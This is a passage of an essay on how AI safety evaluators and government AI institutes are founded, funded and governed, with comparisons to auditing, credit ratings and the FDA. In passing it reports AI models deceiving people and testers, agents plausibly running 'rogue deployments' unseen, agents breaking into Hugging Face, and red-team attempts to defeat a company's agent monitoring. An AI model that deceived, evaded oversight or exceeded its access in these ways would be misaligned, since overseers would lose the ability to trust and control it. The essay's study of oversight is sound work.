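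This is a good defence of the choice governments made in 2023, but a weaker one for keeping the arrangement. The US government also had a good reason to borrow manufacturers' engineers in the 1940s, but the practice went wrong decades later, after the FAA gave manufacturers control of them. Testers now know much more about what access they need, so a government could write a better law on compulsory testing than it could have in 2023.

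Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind expires around the end of 2028, when the government could reconsider its terms. If it renews the memorandum without deadlines for access or a right to publish, even though its testers know what to ask for, that would suggest a temporary arrangement had become routine.

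## Do evaluators founded outside government develop differently?

Ministers cannot rename METR or Apollo Research or order them to stop publishing, but both organisations need AI companies' consent at least as much as the government institutes do, and they have less to bargain with. Their founders also had to decide at the start who would pay for the work, which a government institute can leave to the treasury.

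### METR's refusal of company money

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit that Paul Christiano set up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the team in 2022 to find out whether AI models could act on their own in dangerous ways. Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early funder of ARC and recommended about $1.5 million for it in 2022. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives at the time was Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. So the team came from the same small circle as the companies it would test, even though no company paid it.

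The team published its first work with companies in March 2023. It had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could obtain money, copy themselves to new computers and avoid being shut down, and concluded that they could not yet do so. In one exercise, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had poor eyesight when it needed help with a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. OpenAI did not let the team train GPT-4 further or test the final version, which weakened the team's reassuring conclusion. OpenAI dates its support for outside tests of early models to GPT-4's launch.

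The team left ARC and took the name METR in December 2023. It has never accepted payment from AI companies, but its policy on donations from their employees has become stricter. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time it accepted donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It still uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models for both research and evaluations.

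METR's refusal of company money is plausibly an imprint of its founding, since the policy has lasted and become stricter while the companies have grown much richer. But METR can also afford to refuse. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about seven times what the American centre gets in a year. Its supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small paid contract with the EU AI Office. The policy would be stronger evidence of imprinting if METR lost its donations and still refused company money.

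METR's work has changed more than its funding policy. It used to focus on what a model could do, and it now also examines how companies monitor their own AI agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report's main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge. Barnes's team was testing for something similar in 2022. Real incidents have since made the subject more pressing, so a new evaluator might well choose it too.

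METR publishes often, but the companies partly control the terms. For the Frontier Risk Report, it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could release, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports. After that, METR still published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It could do so because it is outside government, whatever habits its founders had.

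### Apollo Research's more commercial route

Marius Hobbhahn, a machine learning researcher who had studied at the University of Tübingen, started Apollo in London in 2023. His colleagues included Lee Sharkey, who came from the AI start-up Conjecture. Open Philanthropy was an early funder here too, and the charity Rethink Priorities managed Apollo's finances at first.

Apollo did not need any company's permission to produce its first well-known result, a demonstration for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its researchers had GPT-4 play a trader at an imaginary firm and gave it an illegal tip. The model often traded on the tip and then lied to its manager about why. Apollo's first published test of an unreleased model followed in September 2024, when OpenAI included Apollo's findings on o1 in the document that accompanied the model. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice not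 to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it had deceived the testers too often.

Apollo began with one group testing models' behaviour and another studying their inner workings, a field called interpretability. The interpretability programme did not last, and by 2025 Sharkey and several others from that group had moved to Goodfire, a company that specialises in the field. Apollo's work on deception continued and became its main business.

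Unlike METR, Apollo has not tied its reputation to refusing commercial income. Its website now promotes Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents. If AI companies buy it, Apollo will be selling safety tools to companies whose safety it also assesses.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. Another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also received data. In questions dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why the two groups had received data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything.

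On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not name the organisation or describe the information.

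The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account a week later, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported it alongside the company's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. The three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

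Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. Korbak may have been responsible for talking to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it.

The dispute shows that an evaluator depends on individuals as well as on a signed agreement. Korbak had worked at the British institute, and Balesni had been on Apollo's early staff. People with that background know which records an evaluator would want and can tell the evaluator that those records exist. When they left, METR lost at least one person whose job was to talk to it, but it kept its formal access. On 22 October it published the results of three weeks of attempts to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and in November OpenAI agreed to further assessments.

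The November agreements also limit such conversations. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, another nonprofit, as its first "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects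 to deepen the arrangements.

Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential.

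Transluce accepted tighter limits. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce is taking no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

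The dismissed researchers feared that the affair had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. The assessors could provide some evidence on this by publishing how many employees approached them and how many statements OpenAI declined to confirm.

### Who pays the auditor?

The best experiment on how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

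For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most.

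Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more honestly where the central pool paid them, although their training, staff and history were the same in both places. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that founding conditions permanently fix how an auditor behaves. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the repeat measurements.

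Credit ratings provide a longer history. When John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, investors paid for them by buying his books. Moody's started charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

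While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds with high expected fees or weak issuer credit, where S&P had most to gain from giving higher ratings. This was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed in the bond market that year, but using Moody's ratings as a benchmark removes the effect of any change that affected both agencies equally.

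In both cases the payment arrangement lasted a long time, but once it changed, the old behaviour soon faded. Investors paid for ratings for about 60 years, which looks like a founding imprint. S&P's caution about weak companies could have passed for part of its founding character too, but it faded within a few years of the new fees.

### From insurers' money to the stock exchange

A tester can take manufacturers' money for a century and keep its reputation, as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has. Fire insurers hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The next year he opened what became UL with their backing. Insurers lost money when a faulty product started a fire, so they had good reason to want strict tests.

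Manufacturers began paying to have their products tested, and by about 1917 their fees covered UL's costs and the insurers' subsidy had ended. UL became a nonprofit in 1936. In 2012 it turned its testing business into a for-profit company under a nonprofit parent, and in April 2024 the parent sold shares in that company on the New York Stock Exchange for about $950 million.

UL still writes safety standards, tests products against them and lets manufacturers put its mark on products that pass. It has done so through every change in its funding and legal form. The most likely reason is that shops, insurers and local building inspectors continued to ask for the mark, and would have stopped if products carrying it kept catching fire. UL also inspects factories unannounced. But without a comparison like the one between S&P and Moody's, it is hard to tell whether its tests became more lenient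 when manufacturers took over paying for them.

UL's independence also rests on having thousands of customers. If a tester earns the same amount from each client, an angry client can take away 0.02% of its income when it has 5,000 clients, but 20% when it has five. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an AI tester that charges them depends much more on each client than UL does.

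### Rules for independent verification organisations

American legislators have started to write founding rules for private AI evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists five state laws from 2026 that deal with IVOs or similar auditors.

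| State | Month enacted | What the law does | Must companies accept a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | April | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful | No |
| Connecticut | May | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | No |
| Illinois | July | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers for catastrophic risks | Yes, from 2028 |
| California | September | Lets the state approve IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
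| California | September | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further and require IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months.

Kalkar and colleagues propose more detailed rules. On funding, companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a separate administrator would choose the IVO for each job and pay it. On access, the IVO would write down what it needs before it starts, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the company objected. An IVO that could not get enough evidence would report exactly that, so a company could not win a pass by withholding records. IVOs would not be allowed to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. (Several of the paper's writers work for organisations in this field, which would benefit from a well-funded market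 for evaluations.)

The Gujarat experiment supports the funding rule well and suggests that a pool also needs a version of the surprise measurements. Kalkar and colleagues include one, in which an overseer inspects randomly chosen evaluations and slips simulated cases into evaluators' routine work. American accounting, which they use as a model, is weaker than their proposal because companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the compulsory fee pays only for the board that inspects the auditors.

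However, dangerous AI abilities are harder to measure than soot. An engineer in Gujarat could repeat a reading at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because one prompted it better, and often no agreed limit exists to compare those results with. Random assignment also works best with many auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified AI evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors.

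Payment rules would do little to reduce METR's main risk, which is losing access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, a set of independence rules from an association of evaluators, cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a present evaluation. The rules also do not cover recent employment at the company, pending job offers or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that takes no fees may still soften a report so that the company invites it back. Compulsory access with an arbitrator would remove much of that pressure. Factories in Gujarat, for example, had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned.

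The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, is a famous case for separating advice from audit. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Research is mixed on whether selling such services generally leads to worse audits, so the case for a ban is weaker than the case for pooled payment.

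A strict ban would also prohibit useful work. Apollo has tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and its new assessment examines whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. That experience helps Apollo ask good questions, but may also make it harder for Apollo to conclude that methods it has worked on are failing. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. A reasonable compromise would let an organisation help one company with its methods and assess another, or do both for the same company several years apart.

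Companies are meanwhile setting their own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The companies have also promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026, but they would choose and pay those auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories once did. A later law could replace that arrangement, and the Gujarat results suggest that auditors would adapt quickly. But by then both the auditors and the companies would have something to lose from the change.

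## What holds founding choices in place, and what can undo them?

Politicians who create an agency know that their opponents will probably control it one day. They can give it a friendly head and a large budget, but the next government can replace the head and cut the budget. A law is harder to undo, because a new majority has to form and agree on what should replace it. Founders who want their choices to last therefore have a reason to write them into the agency's legal structure.

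In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how an agency's procedures could hold founding choices in place. Legislators can't watch every decision an agency makes, and punishing it afterwards is slow. It is easier to fix its procedures in advance: whom officials must consult, how much notice they must give, what evidence they need and who has to supply it. Under the right procedures, favoured groups learn early about a decision they would dislike and have a way to fight it. McCubbins and colleagues called this "stacking the deck". The agency then goes on serving those groups after the legislators who favoured them have left office.

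The burden of proof is a good example. Since 1962, an American company has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For chemicals already on sale, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and then to choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA worked for ten years on a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress did not change the standard until 2016. The same presidents appointed the heads of both agencies in those 40 years, so much of the difference in the agencies' records is probably due to who had the burden of proof.

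Procedures can't protect founders from everything. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that officials may ignore the law's purpose and that later politicians may want something different. Protecting against one of these dangers increases exposure to the other. A fixed term, for example, makes it harder for a hostile president to remove an agency's head, but also harder for anyone to discipline them.

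Terry Moe doubted that founders control an agency's design. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that an agency's opponents usually have enough allies to demand concessions before it can be created. They don't want it to work well, so they ask for slow procedures, divided authority and plenty of chances to appeal. Supporters add to the problem by imposing detailed rules, because they fear what a hostile government would do with unrestricted control of the agency. Those rules also hamper the agency while its supporters are still in power.

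Moe's cases included two American safety regulators. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, founded in 1972, had to invite outsiders to write a safety standard before it could write one itself. Congress dropped this requirement in 1981. The 1970 law on workplace safety put rule-making in one department and research in another, and gave appeals to a separate commission. Business groups had wanted this division of authority, and it remains more than 50 years later. So an agency's opponents can build in weaknesses that last, though legislators sometimes remove them within a decade.

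Both theories are about legislation, but neither the British nor the American AI institute was created by legislation. Opponents therefore had no bill to weaken, and no procedure protected what the founders wanted. The institutes' lack of powers could be a concession to the industry of the kind Moe described, but it could equally be a result of haste, since ministers set them up within months and had no AI law to put them in.

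### How long do agencies survive?

Founders' designs can matter for decades only if agencies last that long. Herbert Kaufman tested whether they do in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 organisations that existed inside American government departments in 1923, he found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973.

David Lewis got a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had been terminated by the end of that period. Agencies were at particular risk when politicians who opposed them came to power.

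Part of the explanation is how Kaufman and Lewis chose their agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that had survived until 1923, many of them for decades. He did not count agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation, so he included those that closed soon after they opened.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all agencies close in their first ten years, and 3% of the survivors close in each decade after that.

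| | At the start | After 10 years | After 50 years | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agencies that are already ten years old | 100 | 97 | 86 | 14% |
| 100 new agencies | 100 | 50 | 44 | 56% |

Both rows have the same risk at any given age, yet one looks like Kaufman's result and the other like Lewis's. The real figures also differ because the studies cover different periods, and because Kaufman defined survival broadly enough that an organisation could count as alive after a change of name or department.

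The pattern in the example is roughly realistic. Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis found in 2004 that an agency's risk of closure rises in its first years and falls later. The AI institutes are still in the years when that risk is high, so Kaufman's 85% survival rate does not apply to them.

Legal form also matters. In a 2004 study, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the president, such as independent commissions, lasted longer than others. A 2002 study of 425 agencies by William Howell and Lewis found that those created by executive action were much less insulated than those created by legislation. Together, the findings suggest, but don't prove, that a statute helps an agency survive. Congress may give the strongest protection to agencies that already have wide support, which would have helped them survive anyway.

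Two British closures suggest that a founding statute can slow a body's abolition without preventing it. Public Health England was an executive agency, which ministers could create or abolish without an act of Parliament. In August 2020 the health secretary announced that it would be replaced, and it closed about 14 months later. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, was established by an act. Ministers announced its abolition in August 2010 but needed a new act to carry it out, and the commission closed in March 2015. The statute gave critics more than four years and a parliamentary debate in which to object.

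### Appointments, budgets and the case against founders

An agency can survive for a century and still do whatever the current government wants. The best evidence is *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), by Dan Wood and Richard Waterman. They studied seven American regulators, including the FDA, the NRC and the Federal Trade Commission. For each one, they collected regular counts of its output, such as inspections or enforcement actions, from the late 1970s into the 1980s. They checked whether the counts changed after political events such as a new agency head, a budget cut, a new law or a critical hearing in Congress.

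The output of all seven agencies changed in response to political pressure. Appointments had the strongest effect, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. The agencies were founded between 1887 and 1977, and some were independent commissions, which Congress had designed to resist such pressure. If imprinting were strong, we would expect at least some of the seven to have carried on as before.

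The study is limited in that it covers the change from President Carter to President Reagan, whose promise to cut regulation made political pressure unusually strong. In earlier work on air pollution, Wood (1988) found that the EPA at first increased enforcement after Reagan took office, and concluded that an agency with resources and conviction can resist political pressure for a while.

Imprinting theory predicts lasting differences between agencies, which Wood and Waterman could not have detected because they looked for changes over time within each agency. Suppose one agency carries out 100 inspections a month and a similar one carries out 50, because their founders had different ideas about how to regulate. A new president appoints new heads, and the totals fall to 70 and 35. Both agencies have responded to politics, but the first still inspects twice as often as the second.

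Politics and founding conditions can both have an effect, as they did in the finance offices that Meyer and Brown studied. But for an AI body, the direction of change may matter more than the starting level. If a new director can cut the number of published tests to zero, the founders' enthusiasm for publishing makes no difference.

### What the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 replaced

Crises do more than ordinary politics to change an agency's powers. The poisoned elixir of 1937 and the thalidomide disaster each led Congress to change the FDA's powers within about a year. Before 1938, the FDA could act only against medicines already on sale. The 1938 law made companies apply before selling a new medicine, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time, usually within 60 days. The 1962 law reversed this default, so that no new medicine could go on sale until the FDA had approved it.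 It also required medicines to be effective and made the FDA apply this test to products it had cleared since 1938. Reviewers eventually assessed more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 ineffective.

The content of both laws came partly from proposals already before Congress. In 1933, reformers had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law, and it had been stuck for years. The elixir deaths prompted Congress to act on it and to add a safety check before sale. The 1962 law matched its crisis less closely. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had kept it off the American market under existing rules. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and his bill included a requirement that medicines be effective. That requirement became law, but his main proposals on prices did not.

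Even if these were refoundings, they did not erase the earlier system. American law still classes bad products as "adulterated" or "misbranded", the categories it used in 1906. In 1994, Congress decided that the FDA must generally show a dietary supplement to be unsafe after it is on sale, which is close to the rule for all medicines before 1938.

Homeopathy is an even clearer case. Royal Copeland, the senator who steered the 1938 law through Congress, had trained as a homeopath, and the law recognised the official list of homeopathic remedies as a standard for drugs. Copeland died days before the law was signed, but the clause is still there. For decades the FDA let companies sell these remedies without the approval that other medicines need. As legal text, the clause is a good example of an imprint, because its source is known and it has long outlasted him.

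The two crises therefore replaced the old method only for ordinary medicines, where there was a disaster to point to and a proposal ready. Elsewhere, the old method remained alongside the new one. An AI disaster would probably have a similar effect. The bodies created in response would depend on which bills legislators already had available, and the parts of the present system unrelated to the disaster would survive.

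### Control moves to the White House and Downing Street

In 2026 the heads of both governments took closer control of their AI testers without needing a new law. In Washington, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the American centre. Then in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the same two officials, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

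People disagree about whether the centre's staff should report to the White House, even informally. ABC News reported that some critics fear the executive branch is politicising decisions on matters such as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

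The second view has some merit. Britain's first AI taskforce reported to the prime minister and quickly got money and access. But influence that depends on one person's interest disappears when that person loses interest or leaves. Reporting directly to the White House also gives it a say over findings that may embarrass it.

Britain's changes came in July, when the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The taskforce reports to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and to the head of the civil service. The taskforce's job is to carry out the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services. The announcement also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the new Office for the Prime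 Minister and the Cabinet, which houses the taskforce.

The Cabinet Office cited the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as a model, just as Rishi Sunak's government had in 2023, so a template from the pandemic has lasted through a change of governing party. But the whole civil service shares that template, so we can learn little from it about the institute's own founding.

These events arguably support the rival explanation. The two institutes began very differently, one with a large budget near the prime minister and the other with a small budget inside a standards agency, yet both came under closer control from the top within a few months of each other. AI had become more important to heads of government, and that explains the timing better than anything that happened in 2023. But the founding did determine how easy the move would be. If Parliament or Congress had set up these bodies at arm's length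 from government, the changes would have required legislation, or at least a public argument.

### Should Britain's testers have legal powers?

Britain nearly took that route. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the government meant its AI bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute warned that there was no consensus on which risks to tackle first, and that nobody knew what future systems would be able to do.

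The AI bill did not appear. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The UK government made no commitment and replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. According to Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026), the Financial Times was reporting by March 2026 that an AI bill was unlikely to feature in the government's programme that May.

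The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies the effects of data and AI on society, called for a dedicated regulator that July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but found that the testing was not connected to any regulatory action. When testers discover a danger, nobody is responsible for making the company deal with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the regulator to be able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release, and step in when it identified harm.

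*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard three-part account of accountability, in which an overseer can observe what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA's system for AI medical devices as strong on this measure, partly because the FDA can order recalls and withdraw its authorisation, though he acknowledges that the rating is one analyst's judgement. Britain's institute can observe some of what companies do, with their consent, but cannot impose consequences.

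Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July. He pointed out that the institute already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, although he did not rule out legislation, as eWeek reported. His argument was fair at the time, but in September the White House asked companies to hold new models back from British testers, and the voluntary system did not work for 17 days.

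A power to compel access might not have prevented this. The companies are American, and they would have faced a British legal demand and a White House request at the same time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Britain's real leverage would be to make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might delay its British launch instead. Still, a law would have given the companies a reason to argue with Washington, which goodwill alone did not give them.

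The main objection to making the institute a regulator is that it would end the cooperation that makes the tests useful. Companies give the institute their engineers' time, versions of models without safeguards, and details of how their filters work. If the testers could also fine them or block a release, company lawyers would want to check every message first. RUSI found that companies were more reluctant to share access with the EU AI Office because it is a regulator, which gives this worry some support.

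American aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. The FAA wanted pilots to report their own near misses, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional mistakes that pilots report promptly. The scheme has run for 50 years alongside an enforcement agency because the people who receive the reports do not punish anyone.

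This suggests separating the power to obtain a model or a record from the power to penalise, which people in the British debate often combine. The NTSB, for instance, can subpoena evidence from an airline but cannot fine it. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a right of access and leave enforcement to a separate regulator, which is compatible with the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal. Companies would probably be a little less forthcoming than they are now, but the institute would no longer lose all access when one of them refuses.

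Moe's work suggests a risk in separating research from enforcement, because American business groups asked for that separation in order to weaken the regulator. Separation does most harm when the enforcer has no right to see the research findings. A British law that separates the two would need to specify what the institute must share with the enforcer, and when.

### Where legislation stands

Narayan returned to the subject at Imperial College London on 12 October. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. Then, in 1833, Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws, and called the institute's specialists a modern example. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

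The comparison is good, but it supports the other side at least as well. The four inspectors of 1833 could do things that more than 100 AI specialists cannot, because they had a legal right to enter any mill covered by the act and, at first, could make regulations and act as magistrates.

The government's proposal so far is narrower. It plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had already prepared to protect essential services from attack. As in 1938, rules that a newer danger made urgent would be added to a bill that was already available. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and make sure that someone can review them properly. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's value will depend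 on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident.

The Commons committee asked for much more in November, including a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. On 30 November, Burnham gave MPs four principles for an international agreement, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the accompanying measures. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the budget included another £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence. He announced no bill to give the institute powers.

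| Gap the committee identified | Government's position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain models | Companies asked to cooperate with the institute |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Amendments promised to the cyber security bill |
| No independent check on safety claims | A principle for international agreement, possibly with experts working inside the companies |
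| No power to restrict or halt a release | No bill announced |

Burnham told the MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript published by Byrne. He wants other governments to agree to the principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An international agreement would suit a country that hosts few of the leading AI companies, but it would also give ministers a reason to delay a domestic law until the talks are over.

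The bill that a US House committee advanced in June would give the American centre a basis in statute. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes a different kind of proposal, which concerns the companies. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to define which models are capable enough to pose serious risks. Developers of those models would then have seven days to report events such as a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown.

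A statute would protect the American centre from a president who wanted to close it, but it would also make any tasks Congress wrote into it harder to change. The centre's present tasks include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. A commerce secretary added that task by announcement in 2025, and a secretary could drop it the same way. If Congress copied the present list into law, a future administration that wanted the centre only to test models would need Congress to amend the statute.
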